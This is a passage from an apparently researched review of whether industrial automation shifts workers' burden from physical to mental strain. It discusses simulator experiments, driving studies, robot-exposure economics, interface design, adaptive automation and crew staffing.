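The disruption in the experiment left out much of what makes a real one hard. Real disruptions usually involve many telephone calls and require signallers to apply special rules. The researchers kept both to a minimum, because calls might have masked the effect of the automation and because it would have been unfair to expose a signaller who applied a rule wrongly. Route-setting software cannot make the calls, so it saves a smaller share of the work when there are many of them. For example, software that halves the time spent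 setting routes would halve the work if there were no calls. If a disruption involved 20 minutes of calls and 10 minutes of route-setting, the same software would save five minutes out of 30, which a busy signaller might not notice.

The signallers in the interviews may also have been describing the change from calm to disruption more than the level of work. A job that suddenly becomes twice as demanding can feel worse than one that is always fairly demanding, even if its peak is lower. Before the closure, Automatic Route Setting lowered workload by 2.63 points compared with manual control. During the disruption that followed, it lowered workload by 1.83 points, about 30% less.

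The closure also lasted only 15 minutes, while signallers at work may deal with the effects of a disruption for hours as delays spread. Each signaller met the same closure three times and probably expected it by the second run, so the experiment could not reproduce the surprise that might make it hard to take over from the software on a real shift.

The area also stayed the same size in all three versions. This was necessary for a fair test of the software, but a railway that buys such software may also give each signaller more track to look after. The interviews would then reflect both changes, while the experiment tested only the software.

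The study compared three ways of working at a screen, so it cannot show what happened when signallers stopped pulling levers. Their mental work could have risen when they moved from levers to screens, then fallen when software began to set the routes.

Six signallers are too few for precise estimates, but each tried all three versions and the differences were large, so the lower ratings with automation are probably real. The experiment cannot show which version would have overloaded them first in a more serious disruption than a closed platform, because even when working by hand they had a little idle time and so had not reached their limits.

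### A simulated chemical plant in Idaho

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States came closer to testing people's limits. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which each operator ran a simulated plant that heated water, mixed it with an imaginary chemical and supplied the mixture to two customers. The operator had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits.

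In a first experiment, 101 psychology students ran the plant after little training. Many lost control and never regained it, which made the results hard to interpret. The researchers then simplified the controls and recruited 16 of the laboratory's staff, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the experiment and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a shutdown before continuing.

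The researchers used four degrees of automation. In manual mode, the operators did everything themselves. In intermediate mode, the computer suggested corrections and carried them out if the operator agreed. In adaptable mode, the operator could hand sections of the plant over to the computer and take them back. In automatic mode, the computer ran everything and the operator watched. Each 20-minute session included two changes in customer demand and two pump faults, and the researchers recorded how long the plant was outside its limits in the minute after each event.

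| | After a customer's change | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Intermediate | 6.7 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Adaptable | 2.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Automatic | 1.0 seconds | 16.7 seconds |

The order of performance with a fault was the complete reverse of the order with a planned change. The automatic plant performed best with a planned change and worst with a fault, and emergency shutdowns after faults were about twice as common as in manual mode. These results show the lumberjack effect in a task that resembles process control.

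On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, participants reported the highest demands in manual mode and the lowest in automatic mode, with the other two modes in between, so the ratings showed no such reversal. But participants filled in the questionnaire only once, at the end of each session, so their answers covered the quiet minutes as well as the faults. Demands could have risen briefly after each fault even when the overall rating was low, but the Idaho results don't show that they did.

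Slow responses to faults may have had causes other than overload. In automatic mode, participants had to switch the faulty pump to manual before they could adjust it, which they had often already done in the other modes. They also had to notice the fault themselves, because a pump could slow down without any direct warning. Participants showed little of the loss of situation awareness that would be expected to slow their responses. When the screen froze and the researchers asked about recent events, participants scored 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode and 5.73 in automatic mode, although the plant stayed out of limits almost three times as long in automatic mode.

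With practice, the time out of limits after a fault, averaged over all four modes, fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 seconds on the fourth. However, these participants met a fault about every ten minutes, far more often than operators of a reliable plant would.

### When a helpful computer adds time pressure

In some experiments, workload does rise with more automation. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes one for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Forty-five students trained on a simplified control room, then followed an emergency procedure for a plant that had lost its electricity supply. Researchers played the rest of the crew.

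A computer worked through the procedure with each student, checking readings and operating controls, and was right about 90% of the time. In one version, it waited for the student to approve or reject each step. In the more automated version, it went ahead unless the student objected within a set time.

Students responded faster with the more automated version, averaging 7.3 seconds instead of 8.8. But they also felt more hurried, rating time pressure on the NASA-TLX at an average of 28 out of 100, compared with 19 when the computer waited for them. Short ratings they gave during the work were also higher overall, as were signs of mental effort in their brain waves and heartbeat.

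The time limit probably caused the extra strain. Students who have to approve each step can take as long as they need, but those who can only object have a few seconds to check the computer's work. Assembly workers made a similar complaint when a countdown showed how long they had left. Changing this one design choice, by allowing more time, might remove most of the extra strain.

The strain was also low for a scenario meant to be a major emergency. The overall NASA-TLX scores were 25 and 22, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students were following a script, so they did not have to decide what to do next, and no real plant was at risk. The experiment also had no manual version, so it cannot show whether the two kinds of automation were easier than working by hand.

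In a further experiment, 31 students used only the version that waited for approval. Watkins and colleagues tried to raise workload by making the computer less exact about where to find the right control, but workload stayed so low that they worried more about underload than overload. Yet the students caught only about 60% of the warnings on a separate set of gauges they were supposed to watch. A low workload rating evidently does not mean that people will use their spare capacity to notice other problems.

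Other nuclear experiments that Watkins and colleagues review suggest that the effect of automation depends on the task:

- Jou and colleagues (2009) found that automation lowered workload when people shut down a reactor but not when they reset alarms.
- Huang and colleagues (2006) found that automatic alarm resetting was faster and took less effort than resetting by hand, but experienced operators still preferred to do it themselves.
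- Qing and colleagues (2021) found that more automated procedures lowered workload compared with paper ones, but also lowered situation awareness.

The operators' preference for resetting alarms by hand makes sense if doing so also helps them keep track of which alarms have sounded. Automating the reset would then save them effort but might leave them less informed.

### What drivers do with the attention they save

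Cars provide much more data. Many new models can steer and control their speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment, much like an operator supervising an automatic process. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies of such cars, covering 1,482 participants. Nineteen took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

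Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in mental workload between driving manually and supervising an automated car. In some of the individual studies workload fell, and in others it did not change. Kim and colleagues (2023) found that it rose, which they attributed to the demands of supervising the system for a long time. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies of only the moment when drivers take back control, so their result, like most of the others, applies to normal operation.

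With the automation on, however, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as using a telephone. This may help explain why their workload did not fall, since automated steering freed some of their attention, which they then used for something else.

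## Robots, stress and mental health across whole workforces

Experiments on automation usually last a few hours at most, so they can't show how years of automated work affect people. If that work often overloaded operators, the effects might eventually appear in national figures on stress, sick leave and mental health. Economists have looked for these effects, mostly by comparing people in regions or industries that gained many industrial robots with people in those that gained few. Most of the people in these studies have probably never operated a robot, so the results are limited as evidence about operators.

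### How economists measure robot exposure

The usual source of robot numbers is the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that asks its members how many robots they have sold to each industry in each country. Its figures don't show which town or factory the robots went to. Economists therefore estimate an area's robot exposure from the mix of industries there:

robot exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of jobs in the area × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

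In this invented example, the car industry goes from 20 to 30 robots per 1,000 workers nationally, the food industry goes from 2 to 4, and no other industry has any.

| | Car town | Food town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs in car-making | 30% | 5% |
| Share of jobs in food processing | 10% | 15% |
| Exposure at the start | 0.30 × 20 + 0.10 × 2 = 6.2 | 0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3 |
| Exposure later | 0.30 × 30 + 0.10 × 4 = 9.4 | 0.05 × 30 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.1 |
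| Increase | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Economists then check whether health changed more in the car town than in the food town. They use job shares and worker counts from an early year, often 1990, so that an area's exposure doesn't rise just because its factories lay people off. The exposure estimate can still be wrong for a particular place, since the plant in the car town may not have bought any robots.

The comparison could also mislead if something else changed at the same time. Suppose American car sales boom. Manufacturers buy more robots and also run their lines faster, so more people get hurt. The robots would appear to have caused the injuries.

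Robot adoption in other countries helps with this problem, because European carmakers don't buy robots in response to a boom in America. If robots spread through the car industry on both continents, it is probably because they became better or cheaper. Economists therefore use European adoption as an "instrument" to predict each American area's exposure to robots, then test whether health changes with predicted exposure. The method fails if something else affects the same industries on both continents, such as a worldwide recession or a surge of imports from China.

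### Fewer injuries and more bad days in the United States

In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used this method with robot data from nine European countries. Their injury records for 2005 to 2011 came from the US workplace safety agency, which collected them from about 80,000 employers a year, mainly larger ones in hazardous industries. For mental health, they used death records and a large telephone survey that asks adults how many days in the past 30 their mental health was not good.

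They also used an index that scores every occupation from 1 to 10 for physical and psychological burden, and classed those above 8 as highly demanding. The table shows the changes that came with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers.

| | Average | Change with more robots |
|---|---|---|
| Work injuries per 100 full-time workers a year | 7.1 | −1.2 (−16%) |
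| Injuries leading to days off, lighter duties or a transfer | 4.2 | −0.8 (−20%) |
| Injuries leading to days off | 2.2 | No significant change |
| Workers in physically demanding occupations | 23.6% | −1.5 points (−6%) |
| Workers in psychologically demanding occupations | 15.5% | No significant change |
| Days of poor mental health in the past month | 3.7 | +0.56 (+15%) |
| Deaths from drug or alcohol abuse | – | +10.5% |
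| Suicides per 100,000 people | 14.5 | No significant change |

(The paper gives an average of 391 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 people. This would be nearly half of all deaths in the country, so there is probably a mistake in the units, and the percentage is safer to use.)

Average exposure rose by 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers between 2005 and 2011, much less than one standard deviation. The researchers calculated that this increase prevented about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers and increased days of poor mental health by 4%.

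Manufacturing accounted for the fall in injuries, with 1.75 fewer per 100 workers, and services showed no clear change. Gihleb and colleagues also found that injuries had not already been falling faster in the areas that later gained the most robots, which makes it more likely that robots were responsible. The paper describes this check only for injuries, so the mental health result has less support.

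Even a real fall in the injury rate does not prove that anyone's job became safer. Suppose 15% of a factory's 20 welders and 5% of its 80 other workers get hurt each year, which makes seven injuries per 100 workers. If robots replace ten of the welders, who then leave, the rate falls to about 6.1 per 100, although the other 90 people face the same risks as before. The first premise of the five-step argument, that automation removes physical strain from operators, is about the people who stay, so a fall like this does not support it.

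### Too many bad days for so few robots

The American results at first appear to show the trade-off on a national scale, with less physical strain and worse mental health. HealthDay reported in *Are Workplace Robots Bringing Mental Harm to U.S. Workers?* (2022) that American workers "stress out when they have to work alongside robots".

But Gihleb and colleagues did not know who worked alongside robots, and their telephone survey included adults without jobs. There were also far too few robots for direct contact to explain the result. An increase of 0.56 days a month means about 560 extra bad days for every 1,000 adults. Even if all those adults had jobs, there would be only 1.34 extra robots among them, so each robot would have to cause more than 400 bad days a month, equivalent to making every day bad for about 14 people.

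The injury result also looks too large for so few robots. A fall of 1.2 injuries per 100 workers amounts to nearly nine fewer injuries a year for each extra robot. This is partly because manufacturers own most of the robots and also supplied more than half of the injury records, so the workers in the records had more robots around them than the area average suggests. The estimates may also include the effects of other changes in industrial areas, though the results held up when the researchers tried to rule out several of these, including competition from Chinese imports.

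Gihleb and colleagues offer an economic explanation for the mental health result. Their data confirmed an earlier finding by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo that robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. People could feel worse because they or their neighbours had lost work or feared losing it. Giuntella told HealthDay that American workers worry about losing their jobs to robots because the law protects them less.

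The index of occupations is a more direct test of whether work became mentally harder, and it showed no significant change. But the estimate was imprecise. The change in the share of workers in psychologically demanding occupations could have been anywhere from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.4, which would almost match the fall in physically demanding work. The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. If a machine operator who used to load parts by hand now supervises four robots under the same job title, the index would miss both the physical relief and any extra mental load.

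### Lighter work in Germany

Germany has more robots per worker than the United States, and the German Socio-Economic Panel surveys the same people every year. Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 of them from 1994 to 2016. They based each person's exposure to robots on the industry that person worked in at the start, and checked whether their answers changed as robots spread through that industry.

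A one standard deviation increase in exposure reduced the chance of reporting a disability by 5% and the chance of having a highly physical job by 4%. The second result is less certain because it was statistically significant only at a looser threshold. The share of people in psychologically demanding occupations hardly changed, and the estimate rules out a rise of more than about 0.3 percentage points. Satisfaction with work and life did not change significantly either.

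People might change industries because of robots, so the researchers also estimated exposure from the trade they had trained for when young. This gave larger falls in disability (29%) and highly physical work (16%), and job satisfaction rose by about 5%.

In Germany, robots seem to have eased physical strain without harming mental health. Gihleb and colleagues think this is because German workers had less reason to worry about their jobs. They cite Dauth and colleagues, who found that robots did not cause disruptive job losses there. Manufacturing employment shrank mainly because young people took their first jobs in other sectors, and factory workers in the most exposed industries were less likely to become unemployed. If mental strain came mostly from operating automated equipment, German workers should have shown it at least as clearly as Americans, because they had more robots.

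### A second German study with a different answer

In *Are they coming for us?*, Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner (2024) used the same German survey to compare workers in 14 manufacturing sectors between 2002 and 2018, and found that mental health did get worse. Workers in sectors with more robots worried more about losing their jobs and felt they achieved less at work, which explained most of the link between robots and poorer mental health.

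The researchers had thought robots might increase people's sense of achievement by taking over dull tasks. They suggest that workers instead felt less connected to the finished product, according to *Humans vs. machines?* (2024), an article from WU Vienna, Abeliansky and Prettner's university. Prettner also says the effect does not come from a general dislike of technology.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably what they measured. Abeliansky and colleagues used people's own reports of their mental health. Gihleb and colleagues describe their German result as no significant effect on mental health, but they measured the psychological burden of people's occupations and their satisfaction with work and life. Someone can feel anxious for weeks without changing occupation and still say they are fairly satisfied with life.

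The studies also covered different people. Everyone in the later study worked in manufacturing, while the earlier one included people from all industries and continued to follow those who left a factory for an office. Averaging across all of them could have hidden a modest effect on factory workers.

The studies also calculated exposure differently. In a 2019 draft of the later study, Abeliansky and Beulmann measured "robot intensity" as robots divided by employment. This ratio can rise when a sector cuts jobs without buying any robots, and the cuts would give the remaining workers a good reason to worry that is unrelated to new robots. Gihleb and colleagues avoided this by keeping employment fixed at an earlier level. Both the draft and the final article by Abeliansky and Beulmann used an instrumental variable, which should reduce the problem.

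The effect was small. Vasiakina and Dudel (2024), in *From Efficiency to Illness*, report that a 1% increase in robot intensity went with a drop of 0.0047 points on the mental health index. Doubling the number of robots per worker would then lower it by between a third and half of a point. Researchers usually scale this index to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so few workers would notice such a change.

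It is also unclear which workers suffer most. The 2019 draft by Abeliansky and Beulmann found the strongest effects among younger workers and those in mid-level occupations. The 2024 article, with more years of data, found them among workers close to retirement and in low-skilled jobs. The overall result changed less between the two versions than these details did.

### Jobs that a machine could take over

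Other researchers study the risk of automation rather than the number of robots. In a study published as a journal article in 2026, Vasiakina and Dudel used data on 24,381 German employees from 2013 to 2022. They classed a job as highly automatable if routine tasks made up more than 70% of it, as they did in about 19% of the jobs in their sample.

People in these jobs rated their health 0.026 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, and their satisfaction with it 0.053 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to have taken any sick leave in the past year, which 63% of the whole sample had done. They did not report significantly more anxiety or visits to the doctor. Vasiakina and Dudel conclude that the health problems were minor, and note that employees in Germany can stay at home for up to three days without a doctor's certificate.

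When the researchers lowered the cut-off for a highly automatable job from 70% routine tasks towards 30%, most of the effects shrank and the one on sick leave disappeared, as one would expect if routine work or the threat of automation harms health. However, when they compared people only with themselves at other times, the effects on health ratings and sick leave were no longer statistically significant. Fewer than one person in 20 moved into or out of a highly automatable job, so this stricter test relied on few job changes. The simpler comparison could be misleading because people in routine jobs may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

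A more basic problem with using this study to test the claim about overload is that a highly automatable job is one that a machine could do but a person mostly still does. A worker who packs boxes by hand all day may have such a job, while an engineer in a heavily automated control room may not. The study is therefore better evidence about repetitive work and fear for the future than about supervising machines.

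Findings from other countries are mixed. Vasiakina and Dudel review research in which more robots were associated with better mental health in China, while French workers who reported more automation at work were more likely to have depression or an anxiety disorder. In Australia, people in highly automatable jobs had worse physical health than others but about the same mental health. If automation generally caused mental strain, the results should be more consistent.

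### What workers say about their own jobs

Surveys can ask workers directly about their work. The Netherlands has an especially useful one, in which the research organisation TNO and the national statistics office, CBS, question more than 50,000 employees a year. Van der Torre, van Dam and Kampert (2026), in *De toekomst van werk volgens werknemers en werkgevers* (The future of work according to employees and employers), compare the answers over a decade:

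| Share of employees who reported | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Physically demanding work | 43% | 37% |
| High work pressure, often or always | 38% | 32% |
| Difficult work | 77% | 75% |
| Burnout complaints | 14% | 20% |

In 2025, 37% of Dutch employees still did physically demanding work (TNO and CBS, *Rapport Nationale Enquête Arbeidsomstandigheden 2025*, 2026), and the share with burnout complaints had reached 21% (TNO and CBS, *Factsheet NEA2025*, 2026).

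The mental demands of work did not rise as physical work declined. Fewer people reported high work pressure, and about as many as before said their work was difficult. Burnout rose by six points while physical work fell by six, which on its own would suggest a trade-off. But burnout was most common in education, health care and information technology, and industrial robots are rare in the first two. Van der Torre and colleagues list many other possible causes, including money worries, lack of support from a manager and problems at home.

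National averages could still hide a rise in mental demands among industrial operators, because they are a small part of the workforce. People may also judge difficulty against what they are used to. Van der Torre and colleagues mention case studies in which technology made individual tasks easier but the job as a whole slightly harder, because machines took over the routine tasks. Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983.

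Sociologists at KU Leuven in Belgium surveyed more than 2,800 workers in the metal and textile industries. They found that technology made workers more productive but also increased work pressure and stress, as Baijens (2026) reports in *Nieuwe technologie verhoogt efficiëntie maar ook stress* (New technology increases efficiency but also stress). Manual workers and those with less education more often said their work had become more stressful and complex, while managers and office staff more often found technology helpful.

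This evidence is closer to the original claim because it comes from industrial workers describing their own jobs. But the extra load came especially from digital systems meant to support workers, such as information and communication systems. These give people more to read and answer without necessarily removing any lifting, so the physical relief and the mental strain may have come from different equipment. The workers also judged the effect of technology themselves, and some of the pressure may have come from higher targets introduced at the same time.

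An earlier study by the same university, for a union of metal and textile workers, found that most manual workers did not feel involved when their employers introduced new technology. According to VRT NWS's *Are you suffering from techno stress?*, older manual workers in particular felt what the researchers called "technostress".

Employers tend to be more positive. ifaa's *Neue AI@Work Umfrageergebnisse zeigen* (2026) reports that companies in a survey by a European employers' institute said artificial intelligence (AI) was already relieving their staff. However, the companies were describing the AI application that had benefited them most, so their answers leave out the systems that went badly.

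### The third of Dutch workers who expect harder work

NL Times' *One-third of workers expect AI to make their jobs mentally harder* (June 2026) reported on the Dutch study under a headline that overstated the findings. The researchers asked about mentally harder work only among employees who thought their job would change within five years, and 34% of that group expected it. The group made up just over 30% of all employees, so only about one in ten of all employees said they expected mentally harder work. The question also covered changes of any kind, not just AI.

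Even among people who expected their job to change, more thought it would become easier (40%) than harder (28%). People in health care (54%) and education (45%) were the most likely to expect mentally harder work. People in manual occupations, including industrial ones, differed mainly in being more likely to expect physically lighter work.

These are also predictions, and past predictions about work have not always come true. Van der Torre and colleagues note that experts often describe technological change as speeding up, but the share of employees who experience such a change each year has not grown since 2016. Van der Torre told NL Times that work becomes more intensive if "only the difficult" tasks remain. That may be right, but the survey shows only that some workers expect it.

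### Insecurity, pace and lost control

The main difficulty with all these figures is that they measure mental health rather than mental workload. Workload concerns the current task, while mental health covers how someone has felt over weeks or months, for reasons that may have nothing to do with work. Operators can have excellent mental health despite a heavy workload, or be depressed with very little to do all day.

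Fear of losing a job is the best-supported rival explanation. Abeliansky and colleagues found it to be one of the two main links between robots and poor mental health. *The hidden costs of technological change* (2025), from the same German research institute as Vasiakina and Dudel's study, reports that job insecurity and worries about money explained more of the link between highly automatable jobs and poor health than factors specific to automation did. Men's physical health was an exception, because these worries only partly explained why it was worse.

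Vasiakina and Dudel also cite American research by Nazareno and Schiff, who found that people whose jobs were easier to automate had worse health but less stress at work. If overload had damaged their health, they should have reported more stress. Worries about the future, low pay or boredom would fit both findings better.

The pace of work could also explain some of the results. About 40% of Dutch employees say technology lets them do more in the same time, according to van der Torre and colleagues. If an employer responds by raising targets, people may feel more strain even when the technology makes each task simpler, as on the Swedish assembly lines with countdown clocks.

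Another possible explanation is that workers lose control over how they work. In the same Dutch survey, 27% of employees who used new technology said it had increased supervision or monitoring, and Karasek's model predicts more strain when people have less say over demanding work. A comparison of two car-industry firms by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, fits this explanation. Both firms used digital systems to manage workers, but stress was lower at the Italian firm, which had involved its workers in introducing the technology, than at the Belgian firm, which managed from the top down. The firms also differed in size and in their place in the supply chain, so worker involvement may not explain the difference in stress.

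These causes can easily occur together. A factory that buys robots may cut jobs, raise targets and install monitoring software in the same year. If a survey measures only mental health, researchers cannot tell how much of a decline came from the mental work of supervising the robots.

### Data that could separate the causes

Knowing which workers use the robots would help explain why mental health gets worse. Suppose a company puts robots in one of its two halls. If mental health gets worse in both, running the robots cannot be the only cause, and fear of losing jobs becomes a likely one. If it gets worse only in the hall with robots, workload, pace and loss of control all remain possible causes. If the company then lowered the production target in that hall, changed nothing else, and workers recovered, pace would probably be the cause.

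*Are we yet sick of new technologies?* (Arntz, Findeisen and colleagues, 2024) uses a German survey that links employees to their employers and tracks the technology each person used and their health between 2011 and 2019. These data are better suited to separating the causes than industry averages are. To separate them, the survey would also need to record output targets, job guarantees, how much say people have over their work, and mental demand separately from physical demand.

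A yearly survey would still be poor at detecting overload in emergencies. An operator who faces one overwhelming hour every few months may not mention it to an interviewer, and it may have no lasting effect on their mental health. The five-step argument could therefore be correct even if robots had no effect on national mental health figures.

Control-room records may be more useful for this. Many plants already log every alarm at every desk and record who was on shift. With the operators' consent, researchers could collect short workload ratings after alarm floods and after quiet shifts, then compare each person's ratings, sleep and sick leave between the two. An operator's job security, targets and control over the work rarely change from one week to the next, so they are unlikely to explain differences between shifts in the same week.

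## Whether design, staffing and AI can remove the trade-off

A plant can be highly automated and still have clear screens, useful alarms and enough people on shift. If overload comes from poor equipment and thin staffing, firms could keep automation's physical relief and avoid the mental strain. This objection has some support, because the Milford Haven and Toledo refineries both had badly designed alarms, and removing useless alarms is often cheap.

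Operators also complain about their equipment. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, an interview study at nuclear power plants (NPPs), reports that managing complex screens is a leading cause of psychological stress. Important readings are often several layers deep, so operators spend extra time searching and struggle to stay focused as they switch between screens. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) also warns that alarm systems, procedures and displays may not give control room operators enough support.

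### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted much of what critics of automation had observed, including that people lose track of automated equipment and that it helps them least when their workload is highest. But he blamed these problems on equipment that gives people too little feedback about what it is doing.

One of his examples is a fuel leak on an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was falling even though he was feeding all three engines from another. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, and he saw fuel streaming from the wing. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. Without anyone realising, the autopilot had been correcting for the uneven weight, which had reached about 2,000 pounds.

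Norman suggests that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the crew would have looked for a cause. Norman thought automation was clever enough to take over a task, but not to deal with every problem or discuss it as a colleague would. He proposed making it either simpler or cleverer. He thought designers tend to leave out feedback because the machine works perfectly well without it.

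Colleagues can fail to give feedback too. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not realise, because this captain rarely answered him anyway. Norman points out that no automation was involved. But the case weakens his comparison, since a silent colleague may help no more than a silent autopilot. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and 25% of the aircraft hit the ground.

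Making information available is not enough either. The turned wheel was in view of all three crew members. In an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed it again, even though he had read the accident report. Norman conceded that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that would point out any developing problem without becoming an irritating "back-seat driver". Poor feedback was therefore a design fault, but designers in 1989 could correct it only for problems they had thought of.

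The fuel leak is also relevant to staffing, though Norman does not make that connection. The third member of the crew noticed the leak, and Norman mentions elsewhere in the paper that newer airliners needed only two crew members.

### Displays that show how a process works

Engineers have tested part of Norman's argument with ecological interfaces, displays that show the physical relationships in a process as well as separate readings. An ordinary screen might show the flows into and out of a tank as two numbers. An ecological one might draw them as two bars and join their ends with a line that slopes when the flows differ, so the operator can see an imbalance without subtracting.

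Anokhin and Ivkin, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, tested such a display in a full simulator of the Leningrad nuclear plant. It covered the large drums that separate steam from water. The water level in these drums is hard to control by hand because it can at first move the wrong way. Cold water shrinks the mixture of steam and water, so an operator who adds water to raise a falling level may see it fall further. If the operator then adds more, the level rises sharply as the water heats and may trip the reactor's protection system. The new display showed the balance of flows and predicted the level for the next three minutes.

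Six licensed operators each did four exercises and three realistic scenarios, first with the ordinary equipment and then with the new display.

| Result over 42 runs | Ordinary equipment | Ecological display |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic power reductions | 4 | 2 |
| Full reactor shutdowns | 4 | 0 |

Operators also responded faster with the ecological display in 92% of cases and finished faster in 80%.

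The comparison gives the new display an advantage, because the operators had already practised the same tasks. With the ordinary equipment they also had to walk between the desk and panels at the back of the room, so some of the benefit may have come from having everything on one screen. A later journal article by Anokhin, Ivkin and Dorokhovich, *Application of ecological interface design in nuclear power plant (NPP) operator support* (2018), reports that the display considerably reduced mental load. But they admit that they relied on operators' own reports and used no proven method to measure it. They also found that the most experienced operators were the most sceptical of the display, although these operators too handled complex situations better with it.

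The time saved was smaller when the automatic level controller failed. The display showed that the water was out of balance, but not that the controller was giving wrong commands, so operators waited to be sure before taking over. This supports Norman, because the operators lacked information about the automation.

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) ran a better-controlled trial that varied the order of the displays. Six licensed nuclear crews worked through six scenarios with traditional displays, an improved version of them, or ecological ones. Procedures covered the faults in only three of the six scenarios. A process expert scored the operators before and after the first alarm.

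The ecological displays had a clear advantage only before the first alarm, and only in scenarios that procedures did not cover. Once the alarms began, the three types performed similarly. Operators rated their workload lower with both the ecological and the improved displays than with the traditional ones, so a display does not have to be ecological to reduce workload. All three types used the same alarm screens, so the trial could not test whether better alarms would also have helped.

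Such a display may therefore reduce overload mainly by helping operators notice a problem early and prevent an emergency. There is less evidence that it makes an emergency easier to handle once it has started. Operators may also need help deciding what to do. Jamieson (2007) found in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* that professional operators in a petrochemical simulator worked faster and took fewer control actions with an ecological display. They diagnosed faults better only when the display also included information about their tasks.

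### Automation that responds to the operator's load

Another approach is to change how much the machine does during the shift. In adaptive automation, the machine takes over tasks when the operator is busy and returns them when things are quiet. The system has to repeat three steps:

1. Estimate the operator's load from bodily signals, mistakes or events in the plant.
2. Decide whether the load is high enough to justify a change.
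3. Take over a task or hand one back, and tell the operator.

The second step is harder than it looks because each handover changes the operator's load. Suppose software takes over a task when the load passes 80% of the operator's capacity, and the task accounts for 30 percentage points. At a load of 85%, the software takes over and the load falls to 55%. If the software hands the task back whenever the load is below 60%, it does so immediately, the load returns to 85%, and the software takes over again. To prevent this cycle, the software must wait until the load is below 50%, so that returning the task does not push it past 80%.

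*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies comparing adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Workload was about half a standard deviation lower with adaptive automation (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.75). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person using it would report less workload than about 69% of people in the comparison groups. Performance improved by 0.35 standard deviations, and safety-related measures by 0.30.

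These figures are encouraging, but part of the benefit may come from having automation at all, because some of the comparison groups worked by hand. The confidence intervals for workload, performance and safety are also exactly the same width, which is unusual for different sets of measurements and suggests that the intervals are only approximate.

The benefits seem to depend on what triggers the change. According to Johnson, they were largest when the system responded to the operator's state, smaller when it responded to events such as a fault, and smallest when it responded to poor performance. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when their poor performance triggered the automation, which may explain the last result. People may not want a machine to take over a task when they are about to correct a small mistake themselves.

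Even with better measurement, adaptive automation often cannot take over the most demanding task in an abnormal situation. It can then help only by taking over other work, such as routine control of a unit that is running normally.

### False readings, surprises and cameras

A system that responds to an operator's state has to measure that state continuously, and the available measures often disagree. Even a fairly accurate measure would cause many unnecessary changes, because overload is rare. Suppose a desk is staffed around the clock for about a week, or 10,000 minutes, and the operator on duty is overloaded for 100 of them. If a sensor detected 90 of those minutes but also gave a false signal in 5% of the others, or 495 minutes, about 85% of its signals would be false.

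*A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) estimates mental load with a camera so that workers do not have to wear sensors. The software tracks where a worker's head and hands point as they assemble a gearbox with a robot. It counts how often the worker's attention moves between areas. It also measures how long their hands stay nearly still while they work with the robot, and treats this stillness as hesitation.

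Ten people, with an average age of about 22, did three tasks of increasing complexity. Their ratings of mental demand rose by 38% from the simplest to the most complex. The camera's overall score was statistically associated with heart measurements in seven of the nine people with usable data. Xiong and colleagues report only p-values, so it is unclear how strong the associations were or whether they all ran in the same direction. They describe the score as a behavioural proxy for workload, not a direct measure. A person's hands may also be still because they are waiting for the robot or resting briefly.

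An operator may also miss a handover and assume the software still controls a task it has returned. Johnson recommends showing who is in control and why, and letting people override the change quickly. But each notice gives operators another message to read when they are already busy.

Surveillance is a separate problem, and more accurate measurement could make it worse. Xiong and colleagues' screen shows live video of the worker beside a workload score. They propose using the score to adjust the robot's movements or the timing of its handovers, but an employer could use the same data to compare workers or find out who has time for more work. Workers who expect this may feel more strain, especially if they have little say in how the data are used. The employer could reduce the risk by showing the score only to the worker and deleting the video immediately.

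Some designs adjust the automation without monitoring the operator. The software can respond to the alarm rate, or the operator can decide when to hand over a task. In Sauer and colleagues' experiments, people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the level of automation themselves. But choosing takes attention too, and in the simulated Idaho plant, operators who could hand over sections of the process recovered from pump faults more slowly than those working by hand.

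### Who pays for a larger crew

Better equipment doesn't help much if the firm uses it to justify a smaller crew. Suppose two operators each run one unit of a plant, and each unit takes up 30% of an operator's capacity in normal conditions but 80% when the shared steam supply fails. From ordinary shifts, a manager could reasonably conclude that one person can run both units at a load of 60%. The next time the steam fails, that person's load will be 160% because of the staffing decision, since the automation hasn't changed.

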